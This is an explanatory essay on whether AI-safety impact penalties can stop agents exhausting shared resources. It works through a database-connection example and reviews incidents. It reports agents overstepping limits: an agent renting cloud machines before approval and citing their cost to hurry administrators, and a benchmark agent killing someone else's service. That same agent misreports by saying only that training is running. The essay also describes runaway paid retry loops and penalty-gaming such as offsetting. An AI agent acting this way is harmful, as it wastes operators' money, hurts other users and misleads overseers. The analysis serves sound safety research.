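# Do side-effect penalties help when AI agents exhaust shared resources?

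## What counts as exhausting a shared resource

AI safety researchers have proposed impact penalties to keep artificial agents from doing incidental damage. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and in much of this research it learns from a numerical reward. The penalty reduces that reward according to how much the agent changes its surroundings or its later options.

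Most agents that companies run today are language models with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as running a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Such agents can use up computing power, database connections, request allowances or money that other people were counting on, and there are recorded cases of both overspending and overload. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), a paper on database design, estimates that one agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. It is not obvious whether an impact penalty would help, because its inventors had other harms in mind.

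*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the modern form of the side-effect problem. It describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The reward gives the robot no reason to avoid the vase, and designers can't list in advance everything a robot shouldn't damage. The paper therefore suggests a general penalty for changing the environment, or a limited "budget" of impact.

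Later work concentrated on irreversible damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, poses the problem of minimising effects unrelated to the agent's goal, "especially those that are irreversible or difficult to reverse". In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) worry about a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment before its designers can correct a badly written objective. The most extreme case is an agent that seeks power. LessWrong's *Impact Regularization*, an index of the literature, lists one motive as preventing highly capable systems from permanently taking control of the future from people.

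Hogging a database fits the usual definition of a side effect fairly well, even though the agent's queries are permitted, it breaks nothing, and the database looks the same an hour later. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who designed one of the main penalties, said on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact on the environment that the agent's objective did not require. Few tasks require every database connection at once. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that an agent can also cause side effects while pursuing a legitimate objective in line with its user's, because its model of the world leaves things out. Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for what people really care about, avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than the party whose action causes them. Starving a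 website of database connections is a clear example. So there is a case for trying side-effect penalties here, but also a fair chance that they measure the wrong thing.

### A bill, a queue and a loss

"Using too much" covers three harms that people often confuse. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts "resource exhaustion" as one of eleven misbehaviours and lists two risks beside it, cost and availability. A language model acts as the judge, reading the agent's logs and flagging infinite loops, very large files, or failed commands that the agent repeats without progress. The rates vary a great deal with the software around the agent's model. On code-writing tasks, the judge flagged GPT-5 in 1% of cases under one agent framework and in 35% under another. The judge can give the same flag to an infinite loop on the operator's own idle machine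 and to one on a server that forty colleagues share, although these are different problems.

One harm is that an agent costs its operator, the person or organisation that runs and pays for it, more than they wanted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' reports of failed delegation, found that agents kept running without meaningful progress in 15.4% of reports and consumed more than the user expected in 9.1%. One user watched an agent make a separate language-model call for each of 50 items when a dictionary lookup would have done. This waste can be expensive, but the loss falls on the operator, who started the agent and can stop it.

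Starving other users is a separate case because the people who lose out may have no say over the agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose agents share a daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that advances its own task. The credits run out well before the reset, and even the agents that used few of them stall. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) list other things that parallel agents compete for, including network connections and rate limits, which are caps on requests or tokens in a given period. The operator may not notice the problem, because the task they assigned finished quickly.

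Overuse of this kind differs from seizing a resource someone else is using. In *ClashBench* (2026), an agent told to start a training job finds the graphics processor running someone else's live service, kills that service, and reports only that training is running. A rule against terminating other people's processes would cover that case, but it wouldn't stop an agent that arrives first from taking everything that is free.

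The last harm is permanent loss, which leaves less of the resource for everyone, including the agent. How easily this happens depends on the resource. A renewable resource returns after use, as a connection does when a program closes it or a per-minute rate limit does when the minute is up. A depletable resource, such as a month's budget, does not. The distinction depends on the time frame, since the budget is renewed on the first of the next month, but a team that uses it up by the tenth has nothing left to spend until then. If several projects share the budget, one project's overspending also becomes an externality, because it leaves less for the others. Some resources are renewable only within limits. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies four language-model agents sharing an energy reserve that replenishes under moderate use and degrades when withdrawals exceed renewal, and suggests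 that the same problem can arise with computing capacity and rate-limited infrastructure.

### One hundred connections

A small example shows how these harms differ. A shop's database accepts 100 connections at a time. Each connection is an open channel through which a program sends queries. The shop's website needs 60 connections at busy hours. An agent is using the same database to prepare a sales report, a harmless task that takes 100 connection-minutes however the agent divides the work.

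| Connections the agent takes | Time to finish | Left for the website | Website's shortfall at busy hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 90 | none |
| 40 | 2.5 minutes | 60 | none |
| 100 | 1 minute | 0 | 60 connections for 1 minute |

The report is ready soonest if the agent takes all 100 connections, but for one minute customers get errors or a page that hangs. A real website would probably keep some of the connections it already had, but the example assumes that the agent gets them all. If the agent takes n connections, where n is more than 40, the website's shortfall is (n − 40) × 100/n connection-minutes. This is 20 if the agent takes 50 connections and 60 if it takes all 100.

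The agent uses 100 connection-minutes in every row, so "too much" here means too much at once. The harm also depends on what others need. At four in the morning, with no customers, taking all 100 connections hurts nobody. Even at busy times the pool has enough capacity for both, since over ten minutes it supplies 1,000 connection-minutes, of which the website needs 600 and the agent 100. Agyemang and colleagues likewise blame poor coordination when coding agents crowded each other out of a service that could have handled all of them in turn.

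Two variants add features that the basic case lacks. In the leak, the agent finishes its report but leaves 20 connections permanently unusable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents answered routine requests by starting background processes with no condition for stopping. The leak harms no customers that day, since 80 connections remain and the website needs 60, but it halves the spare capacity from 40 connections to 20. The next agent can safely take only those 20 and needs five minutes instead of 2.5. A second leak would remove the remaining spare capacity, and a third would leave the website 20 connections short at every busy hour from then on.

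In the crowd, 20 agents share the pool, and each has its own 100 connection-minutes of work. If each requests only 10 connections, together they request 200 from a pool of 100, and the website may get none. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this pattern competitive resource overreach, in which demands that are reasonable for each agent add up to more than the system can carry. The agents need 2,000 connection-minutes in total and the website can spare 40 connections, so they could all finish in 50 minutes without harming the website, either by using two connections each throughout or by taking turns.

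### The penalty in terms of reward

Most impact penalties are defined in terms of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices over time. At each step the world is in some state s. For the shop, the state would include how many connections the agent holds, how many the website holds, and how much of the report remains. The agent picks an action a, such as opening 40 connections. The world then moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

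The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected Q-value of the best action in s′)

Discounting alone is enough to make the agent greedy. Suppose the finished report earns a reward of 1, the reward loses 1% of its value with every minute of delay, and the agent chooses a number of connections once and keeps to it. Taking 100 connections then has a Q-value of 0.990, taking 40 has 0.975 and taking 10 has 0.904. The agent takes 100 because its reward slightly favors speed and includes no penalty for using more connections. The same observation appears on LessWrong about an agent that has to cross a room, where the best policy under time-discounted reward is to sprint and make a huge mess.

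An impact penalty puts something on the other side. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it in a general form that covers most of the proposals:

total reward = task reward − λ × impact

Impact measures how far the state of the world has moved from a baseline, the state used for comparison. The penalty weight, which Turner and colleagues write as λ, sets how heavily the impact counts. The paper that writes the weight as β illustrates its effect with a vase and an omelette. An agent that breaks a vase by walking through it saves a second or two, and even a light penalty outweighs that. An agent that has to make an omelette earns its whole reward by breaking eggs, so the same penalty does not stop it.

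The shop's agent gains only 0.015 by taking 100 connections rather than 40. If a starved website counted as an impact of 1 and a website with its full 60 connections as 0, any λ above 0.015 would deter the agent from taking 100, and it would still finish the report in two and a half minutes. But someone has to supply an impact measure that rates the two cases differently, preferably without telling the agent about websites.

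Many baselines use a special action, "do nothing", which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Doing nothing can have a high Q-value, because a Q-value assumes the best possible play afterwards. Idling for a minute and then taking all 100 connections scores 0.980, slightly better than taking 40 straight away. Outside toy environments the action is hard to define, as Krakovna conceded on AXRP. Amodei and colleagues had already noticed that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all for a robot carrying a heavy box. Similarly, for an agent that is partway through its report and holding 100 connections, doing nothing could mean keeping them, which starves the website, or releasing them, which rescues it.

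### What a proposal has to achieve

A side-effect penalty should at least increase when the website loses its connections. Current ways of measuring side effects suggest that this is easy to get wrong. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents completed 95% of tasks but did the designated harm in 58% of all cases. Their harm tests inspect the environment after the agent has finished, so they can detect a deleted file but would miss a one-minute outage that had already ended. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the whole sequence of actions and counts unauthorised changes to emails, calendars and support tickets, which occurred in 15.2% of runs. But its scoring ignores reads, so it would record no side effects if an agent used all 100 connections for permitted read-only queries.

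The penalty must also let the agent do its work. Any measure of impact can prevent starvation if λ is high enough, because the agent then never opens a connection, but the shop never gets its report. The shop wants an agent that takes 40 connections at noon and, ideally, 100 at four in the morning.

It is unclear whether anyone can apply the proposal to the agents now in use. Researchers tested the early penalties on agents in grids of a few dozen squares, where a computer can list the states and estimate a Q-value for each action. No such list exists for a language model that types commands into a live system. Its operator would have to train the penalty into the model or compute it in the software that turns the model's output into actions. Either way, the operator would have to estimate what the database's other users will soon need.

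The hardest case for side-effect penalties is probably when many agents exhaust a resource together. Most penalties compare what happens if the agent acts with what would have happened if it had not, which is a sensible way to assign blame when there is one agent. But if 20 agents each request 10 connections from a pool of 100, the other 19 still request 190 without any one of them, so the pool runs out whether or not that agent acts.

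## Recorded cases of agents overspending and overloading services

Most public reports of agents overusing a resource are about money. Overspending is easy to notice because it produces an invoice, and the person who has to pay it tells others. An agent that delays a colleague's query for a minute leaves no comparable record. The reported cases are therefore a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs, but they show in some detail how it happens.

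### Five large machines for a hobby network

On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Its members connect their machines through private tunnels and use the same routing methods as real internet providers. Lan Tian (2026) published the exchange and the members' chat logs four days later in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

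The account introduced itself as an AI agent. Its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's key to Amazon's cloud service would expire. The agent asked an administrator to write its registration files because its instructions kept it from writing code in repositories. The members told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

Making an index requires scanning, which means sending a small probe to each address to see which ones respond. DN42 allows this. According to Lan Tian's post, scans are fairly common there, and members usually announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. The task was legitimate, but the way the agent carried it out caused problems.

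*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI help that quotes Lan Tian at length, reports that once its operator had agreed, the agent proposed to scan an entire block of addresses every hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it settled on five Amazon machines with 48 processors each, plus load balancers, which spread traffic between machines. The agent wrote that this would keep its data gathering "unobtrusive".

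No amount of hardware could have done the job, because the block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 10³⁶. One member calculated that probing a single standard subnet of 2⁶⁴ addresses at 100 gigabits per second would take roughly a thousand years, and the block holds 2⁵⁶ such subnets. Almost all the addresses are empty, so a sensible index would cover only the ones in use. InfoQ reports that members estimated a rented server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

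The agent rented the servers before anyone had accepted its plan. It then cited the expense to hurry the administrators, reminding them that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

The agent also rented the machines more than once. Amazon's CloudFormation service builds a set of machines and services, called a stack, from a template file that lists them. If a customer updates an existing stack with an unchanged template, nothing happens. But if the customer creates a new stack from the same template, Amazon builds the whole set again and charges for both. InfoQ reports that the agent applied its template repeatedly and duplicated the stack. Each command was ordinary, but the earlier machines kept running.

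The bill came to $6,531.30. Five machines of that type cost roughly $260 a day in Amazon's cheaper regions, so the original set would account for only about 4% of it. One member complained of 30 servers, which would mean six copies of the stack, but 30 machines would have cost only about $1,550 for the day. The rest presumably came from the other services and from outgoing traffic, which Amazon charges for by volume.

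The members may have caused some of the expense. Lan Tian writes that once the plan looked hostile to them, they reached "a silent consensus" to waste the agent's tokens and its Amazon money. They gave it long calculations about scanning times. They asked for an opt-out procedure, and the agent ended up building a website that listed members' "happiness level". One member sent it to a page of generated nonsense, which the agent recognised as such. The bill may therefore overstate what the agent would have spent if people had left it alone.

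The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, when they saw the charge on their card. They asked DN42's members for donations to cover the cost, but the members refused. Amazon later waived $4,637.30, which reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator also proposed a replacement agent with a restricted Amazon key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the original rate.

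Apart from the bill, the scan threatened to overload the members' connections. Many members run small rented servers with connections of between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second. The agent could have reached the network only through members who agreed to link up with it, so its 100 gigabits per second would have hit their connections first, at 100 to 1,000 times what those connections can carry. Bandwidth is renewable, so a single short scan would have caused only a brief outage, like the shop's bad minute in the example of the 100 connections. Repeating the scan every hour, when it was too large to finish within the hour, would have made the outage continuous.

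None of that happened. The operator was still asking the administrators to accept the agent's registration when they shut it down, so it had apparently never joined. The members lost some time, though several clearly enjoyed themselves. InfoQ reports that the members banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people may take part.

The logs are good evidence of what the agent wrote and proposed, but the evidence for the bill is weaker because it comes from the operator, who was asking for money at the time. One member had suspected a scam from the first message, and a commenter on the forum Hacker News couldn't tell whether the affair was real or performance art.

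### An accounting agent and a bad record

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reports a much larger bill in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which covers the risks of using AI in companies. Pogorelec (2026) took the headline of *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* from that report. Churchill (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, published on the website of a firm that runs its own agents.

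A global financial-services company, which the retelling does not name, had an agent reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and write the company's internal billing databases directly. When it reached a record with a corrupted null value (the marker databases use for an empty field), it called a formatting tool, which failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, using paid calls each time. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Churchill says only that someone eventually caught it.

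Retrying is usually a sensible response to failure. A second attempt often works after a dropped request or a service restart, but it won't repair a damaged record. Programmers therefore distinguish temporary faults from permanent ones, and ordinary software often gives up after a fixed number of tries. A language model that decides its own next step may have no such limit, and it can always come up with a slightly different correction that seems worth trying.

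The figures work out to a little over four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. That rate is ordinary for a business system, but the price is high for a call to a language model, which often costs a few cents. One possible explanation is that agents commonly send the model the history of their work with every call, and providers charge for all the text it processes. If each failed attempt adds one page to the history, the model processes 55 pages over ten attempts and 5,050 over a hundred, which costs about 92 times as much. The cost per call stops rising once the history reaches the longest text the model can accept. It is unknown whether this happened here, or whether the calls went to an expensive service.

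The disrupted transactions matter more to the question of side effects than the bill does, but their cause is unclear. The agent may have kept writing faulty corrections into live records. That is the sort of damage side-effect researchers usually have in mind, and the company could find it afterwards by inspecting the database. Alternatively, the agent's calls may have crowded out other work, which would be starvation, as when the shop's website lost its connections. Churchill favours the first explanation and blames the agent's permission to write to live systems, arguing that an agent that could only propose corrections would have wasted money without affecting anybody's transactions. That is right if the faulty corrections caused the disruption, but an agent with read-only permission could also have caused it through load.

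Churchill also stresses that nobody attacked the agent, so blocking attackers would not have prevented the bill. Churchill concludes from this that adversarial testing would not have caught the fault. That conclusion is a little too strong, because engineers routinely test software with deliberately damaged records, and such a test might well have exposed the loop.

The company is anonymous, which seriously weakens the case as evidence because outsiders can't check the figures or learn what kind of calls the agent was making.

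### A week of failed retries

The same fault can run slowly enough to go unnoticed. In *An Expensive Little Snafu*, artlu describes asking an agent to process one large text file. The call to the language model never succeeded, so artlu did the job another way and moved on. The software running the agent kept finding the unfinished file and retrying in the background.

The set-up used a daily allowance of credit, then switched to a pay-as-you-go account when the allowance ran out, so that work would never have to stop. Each day, the retries used up the allowance in about half an hour and drew on the paid account for the rest of the day. This went on for about a week and cost a couple of hundred dollars before artlu noticed.

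That is little more than a dollar an hour, compared with roughly $50,000 an hour for the accounting agent. The slower loss lasted over a hundred times longer, probably because nothing else went wrong. The fallback account was there to prevent interruptions, but an interruption would have alerted artlu on the first day. If artlu had had only the daily allowance, the other jobs would have stalled within half an hour and the loop would have cost nothing extra.

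In this case, a renewable resource (the daily allowance) and a depletable one (the paid account) also ran out in sequence. Each time the allowance was gone, the loss moved to the paid account. The operator bore the entire loss.

### Loops and full storage in a deliberate test

*Agents of Chaos* is a different sort of evidence because its researchers were trying to make things go wrong. They gave language-model agents email accounts, chat channels, storage and control of a computer, and tested them this way for two weeks. The agents left background processes running after routine requests. These cases show what agents will do under deliberate pressure, but not how often they do it without that pressure.

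In one case, an agent responded to a request for monitoring by starting two processes that would check, wait and check again forever. Each check took almost no computing power. A person who asks a colleague to keep an eye on something usually means for a while, or until it changes. The agent's task ended once the processes were running, so it had no further reason to think about them.

In another test the researchers got two agents to reply to each other's messages. Each reply called for another, so neither agent had a reason to stop first. An early version of the paper said the exchange lasted at least nine days, but the researchers' later report says about one hour. Retellings that still use the longer figure greatly overstate the case. The mechanism is the same at either length, but an hour of messages costs very little.

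In the storage case, the agent had to do even less. A researcher had it keep a growing record of their dealings, then sent it emails with large attachments until the mail server could take no more. The agent accepted each one and did not warn its owner that space was running out. Storage is hard to classify as renewable or depletable because it returns only if someone deletes the files. In practice, it behaves like the leak in the shop example.

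In these tests, the people making requests were not always the agents' owners. An outsider could use up an owner's storage or processing time just by asking, which reverses the usual externality because the harm fell on the agent's owner instead of on others.

### Crawlers that wear out their hosts

The clearest losses to outsiders come from crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages by following links. AI companies use them to gather material for training models and answering questions. Most crawlers are simpler than the agents described so far, and a fixed program rather than a language model may choose every step. They still resemble the shop's agent because they pursue a permitted goal on someone else's machines, and that goal doesn't include the cost to the host.

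The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to automated collection.

The Wikimedia Foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, where they are cheap to deliver. Less popular pages have to come from its central data centres, which costs more. Human readers tend to visit the same popular pages, while crawlers request everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months. Bots therefore accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as human readers.

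Readers noticed the crawlers' effect only when demand peaked. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and for about an hour a few of the Foundation's connections to the internet were full, so some readers had to wait for pages to load. The Foundation is used to such surges and keeps spare capacity for them, but crawlers were already using part of it. This is like the shop's spare connections falling from 40 to 20.

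Small hosts have far less spare capacity. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) that he was spending between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week dealing with AI crawlers. SourceHut was having dozens of brief outages a week. For every project on the site, the crawlers were requesting pages that take a lot of computation to produce, such as those showing who last changed each line of a file.

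Blocking them was hard because the requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, mostly home connections, and each address made no more than one request over any period DeVault looked at, so a limit on requests per address would never have taken effect. This resembles the crowd of 20 agents, except that a single operator may have been spreading out its requests to look like a crowd. The spread of addresses also weakens the evidence a little, since DeVault could not always tell who had sent the requests or why.

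In *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024), Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, reported that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed web pages in May 2024, including almost 10 terabytes in a single day. A fault in the crawler made it fetch the same files repeatedly. The traffic cost Read the Docs more than $5,000, and it blocked the crawler and asked the company behind it for reimbursement. The company received no bill that would have revealed the fault, so the loop could go on until Read the Docs complained.

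### The cases compared

In most of these cases, someone was measuring the program's usage. Amazon metered every machine that the DN42 agent rented, although its billing data can lag by up to a day, and artlu's providers charged for each failed retry. But these measurements didn't trigger anything that would have stopped the program in time, and whoever could stop it often wasn't the one measuring. Read the Docs knew what the crawler was costing, while the crawler's operator, who could have ended the loop, had no reason to check.

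Judging each action separately would have caught few of these programs. The DN42 agent's plan was obviously absurd to anyone who read it, including the members, and a careful reviewer might have questioned a monitoring process with no end. In the other cases, each step looked much like normal work and the harm came from the number of steps, so any penalty that scores actions separately would have difficulty with them.

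| Case | Resource | Who bore the cost | Did anyone meter it? | Did any single step look abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42, the bill | Money: depletable | The operator, $1,894; Amazon gave up the rest | Amazon did, but the operator noticed a day later | Yes, renting five large machines for a hobby network |
| DN42, the proposed scan | Members' bandwidth: renewable | Nobody, because the scan never started | Members objected to the plan before there was anything to meter | Yes, proposing 100 gigabits per second |
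| Accounting agent | Money: depletable; the resource behind the disrupted transactions is unclear | The company, and probably the parties to the transactions | The cloud provider charged for the calls | No, each was one more attempt at a correction |
| artlu's retries | Daily credits: renewable; money: depletable | The operator | Both providers did, but artlu did not notice for about a week | No |
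| *Agents of Chaos*, loops | Computing power: renewable; paid tokens: depletable | The agents' owners | The researchers measured the loop as part of the test | Yes for the endless processes, no for each message |
| *Agents of Chaos*, storage | Storage: returns only when someone deletes files | The agent's owner | The agent gave its owner no warning | No |
| Wikimedia | Bandwidth: renewable | The Foundation and its readers | The Foundation did | No |
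| SourceHut | Server capacity: renewable | DeVault and the site's users | The host did, but counts per address revealed nothing | No, each address made a single request |
| Read the Docs | Money for bandwidth: depletable | Read the Docs | The host did; the crawler's operator had no bill to see | No, each was an ordinary download |

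## Penalties for closing off future states

In most of the recorded cases, each step looked normal, but together the steps caused harm. A penalty based on the resulting state of the world might therefore work better than one based on single actions. The earliest such proposal compares the world with how it would have been without the agent. Later proposals compare what the agent could still bring about.

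### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein consider AIs powerful enough to make simple goals dangerous. Such an AI, told to filter spam, could succeed by shutting down the internet. They propose subtracting a weighted measure of impact, R, from the AI's reward for its task. R measures impact relative to a world in which the AI never started. To make that world possible in principle, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

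Everything an AI does moves some atoms, so the penalty R has to use a coarser description of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing it with millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. In their simplest version, R is the largest difference that starting the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world would change many of them.

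This could work for the shop with 100 database connections. If the list of facts includes the orders the shop takes each minute, a minute without connections changes one of those facts and R goes up. Armstrong and Levinstein leave out facts too closely tied to the AI itself, such as its own electricity use, but a whole county's electricity use can stay on the list if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. By the same reasoning, the list would leave out the agent's own connections but include the website's lost orders, which is roughly what the shop wants.

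But someone has to put the shop's orders on the list. The finished sales report is also a change to the world, so the designer has to exempt it from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, as the 20 agents would. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, and describe this as a patch rather than a general solution.

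Krakovna (2018), in the blog post *AI Safety*, pointed to a different weakness. A penalty on distance from the default treats reversible and irreversible effects equally, so an agent is penalised as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. Krakovna proposed penalising lost possibilities instead. This solves the vase problem but loses the feature that would have helped the shop, because a minute's outage removes very few possibilities.

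### Relative reachability

The alternative starts from a measure of how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent needs if it takes the best route. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the state the agent is already in has reachability 1, a state one step away has 0.99, and a state ten steps away has about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has 0.

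An obvious penalty would be 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which penalizes the agent for making it harder to return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna's post calls this a "what the hell effect".

Relative reachability avoids it by looking at every state instead of just the baseline:

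impact = (1/|S|) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula asks how much harder it has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline. Gains count as zero, and the impact is the average loss. The paper works through a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Ignoring the discount, an agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach two of the four states, so its impact is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can't reach three of them and its impact is 3/4.

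### One hundred connections again

The same calculation works for the shop's pool. Let the state be the number of free connections, from 0 to 100, which makes 101 states. Opening and closing connections is quick, so suppose the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Ignoring the website's own use for now, 100 connections would be free if the agent did nothing.

Now the agent takes all 100 connections for a minute. The state "100 free" had reachability 1 from the baseline and now has 0.99, a loss of 0.01, because the agent would first have to release its connections. The state "0 free" has become easier to reach, which the formula does not count. The other 99 states were one step away before and still are. The impact is therefore 0.01/101, or about 0.0001.

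In the leak, the agent leaves 20 connections permanently unusable, so the states with 81 to 100 free connections can no longer be reached. The state with 100 free loses its full reachability of 1, and the other nineteen lose 0.99 each, for a total of 19.81. The impact is 19.81/101, or about 0.196, roughly 2,000 times the impact of taking the whole pool.

| What the agent does | States it can no longer reach | Impact |
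|---|---|---|
| Takes 1 connection for a while | none | 0.0001 |
| Takes 40 | none | 0.0001 |
| Takes all 100 | none | 0.0001 |
| Leaks 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Leaks 20 | 20 | 0.196 |

The measure is good at detecting the leak, the harm that nobody at the shop would have noticed that day. Closing the connections properly might take the agent an extra minute and reduce its reward by about 0.01. Any λ above about 0.05 would make that worthwhile, even if the agent were penalized for the leak only once.

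This penalty is almost useless against starvation, and raising λ doesn't fix this. Taking one connection has the same impact as taking all 100, so no value of λ makes the agent prefer 40 to 100. If the agent is penalized for every minute it spends away from the baseline, a high λ even encourages it to take more connections, since it incurs one minute's penalty with all 100, two and a half with 40, and ten with 10. At a λ of about 10,000, the penalty outweighs the reward for the report, and the agent stops using the database altogether.

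These figures assume that the agent can return all its connections in one step. If it could only close them one at a time, holding all 100 would have an impact of 0.157 and holding 40 an impact of 0.034, so the right λ could limit the agent to a moderate share. But this would work only because the agent takes longer to return more connections, whether or not the website needs them. A steeper discount helps less. With γ at 0.5, the leak has only 21 times the impact of the seizure, but holding one connection still has the same impact as holding a hundred.

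The description of the state matters even more. If it recorded which individual connections were free, rather than how many, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a single leaked connection would put half of them out of reach. If it included a running count of lost orders, a minute of lost orders would count as irreversible, because the agent can't recover an order that a customer has abandoned. Krakovna said on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. For the shop, that means someone has to decide in advance that lost orders belong in the description.

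### A budget instead of a pool

A depletable resource gives quite different results. Suppose several projects share a monthly budget of $100, and the state is the number of dollars left. The agent can spend any amount in one step but can't recover it. Spending $20 puts 20 states out of reach and has the same impact as the leak, 0.196. Spending all $100 has an impact of 0.98. Each dollar spent adds about 0.0098, so the penalty grows roughly in proportion to spending.

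If λ is 1, an agent that could finish its task for $5 or for $50 would lose 0.44 more by taking the expensive route, so it would take that route only if it were much better. A penalty like this could have given the accounting agent a reason to stop repeating its paid calls, if the company's money was part of the state and the agent recalculated the penalty during the task. With artlu's retries, the penalty would have been much larger for spending from the paid account than for using the daily credits.

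The penalty doesn't depend on who else needs the money, so it is the same whether the budget belongs to the agent's operator alone or five teams share it. It does depend on how long a step lasts. If a step is one minute, a three-week wait for the next budget is about 30,000 steps, and the money counts as permanently lost. If a step is one day, spending the whole budget 20 days before it renews has an impact of about 0.18 rather than 0.98. Without a discount, the impact is zero because the money eventually comes back.

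### The choice of baseline

So far the baseline has been a pool that the agent left alone. Krakovna and colleagues compared three ways of defining the baseline and built small gridworlds to show how each could go wrong. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts. An agent scored 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the behaviour they were trying to avoid.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, meaning that it usually left the dish alone. With relative reachability and a starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0. The agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because an eaten dish makes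 many states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The sushi problem also arises with the connection pool. Suppose the agent starts work at four in the morning, when all 100 connections are free. At nine the website opens 60 connections, which the agent can't close. The agent can no longer reach the states with 41 to 100 connections free, which gives an impact of 0.588. If the agent instead opens every connection before nine and leaves them idle, the impact is only 0.0001, because it can always close its own connections. A penalty meant to stop the agent from disturbing anything would therefore reward it for keeping the website's customers out.

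The inaction baseline is instead the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere, and agents with this baseline scored close to 1. The vase gridworld shows a different fault. There, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the paper calls offsetting.

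In the shop example, suppose an agent's task is to repair the 20 leaked connections. Without the agent, only 80 connections would be free, but after the repair 100 are. The state "80 free" is now one step further away than in the baseline, so the agent is penalized 0.0001 a minute for succeeding. Once it has its reward, it can remove this penalty by opening 20 connections and holding them without using them. The penalty is tiny, but the agent has no incentive to leave those connections free.

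The stepwise inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. After the rescue, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This version did well in both gridworlds, and the 2018 paper recommended it. Because the comparison covers one action at a time, predicting delayed effects requires simulating what would follow if the agent then did nothing more.

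In the connection pool, whether the stepwise baseline encourages an agent to keep the connections it has taken depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that open connections stay open, then once the agent holds all 100, keeping them is the default and incurs no penalty, while closing them incurs a penalty of 0.0001. If it means that the connections close, the agent is penalized for keeping them instead.

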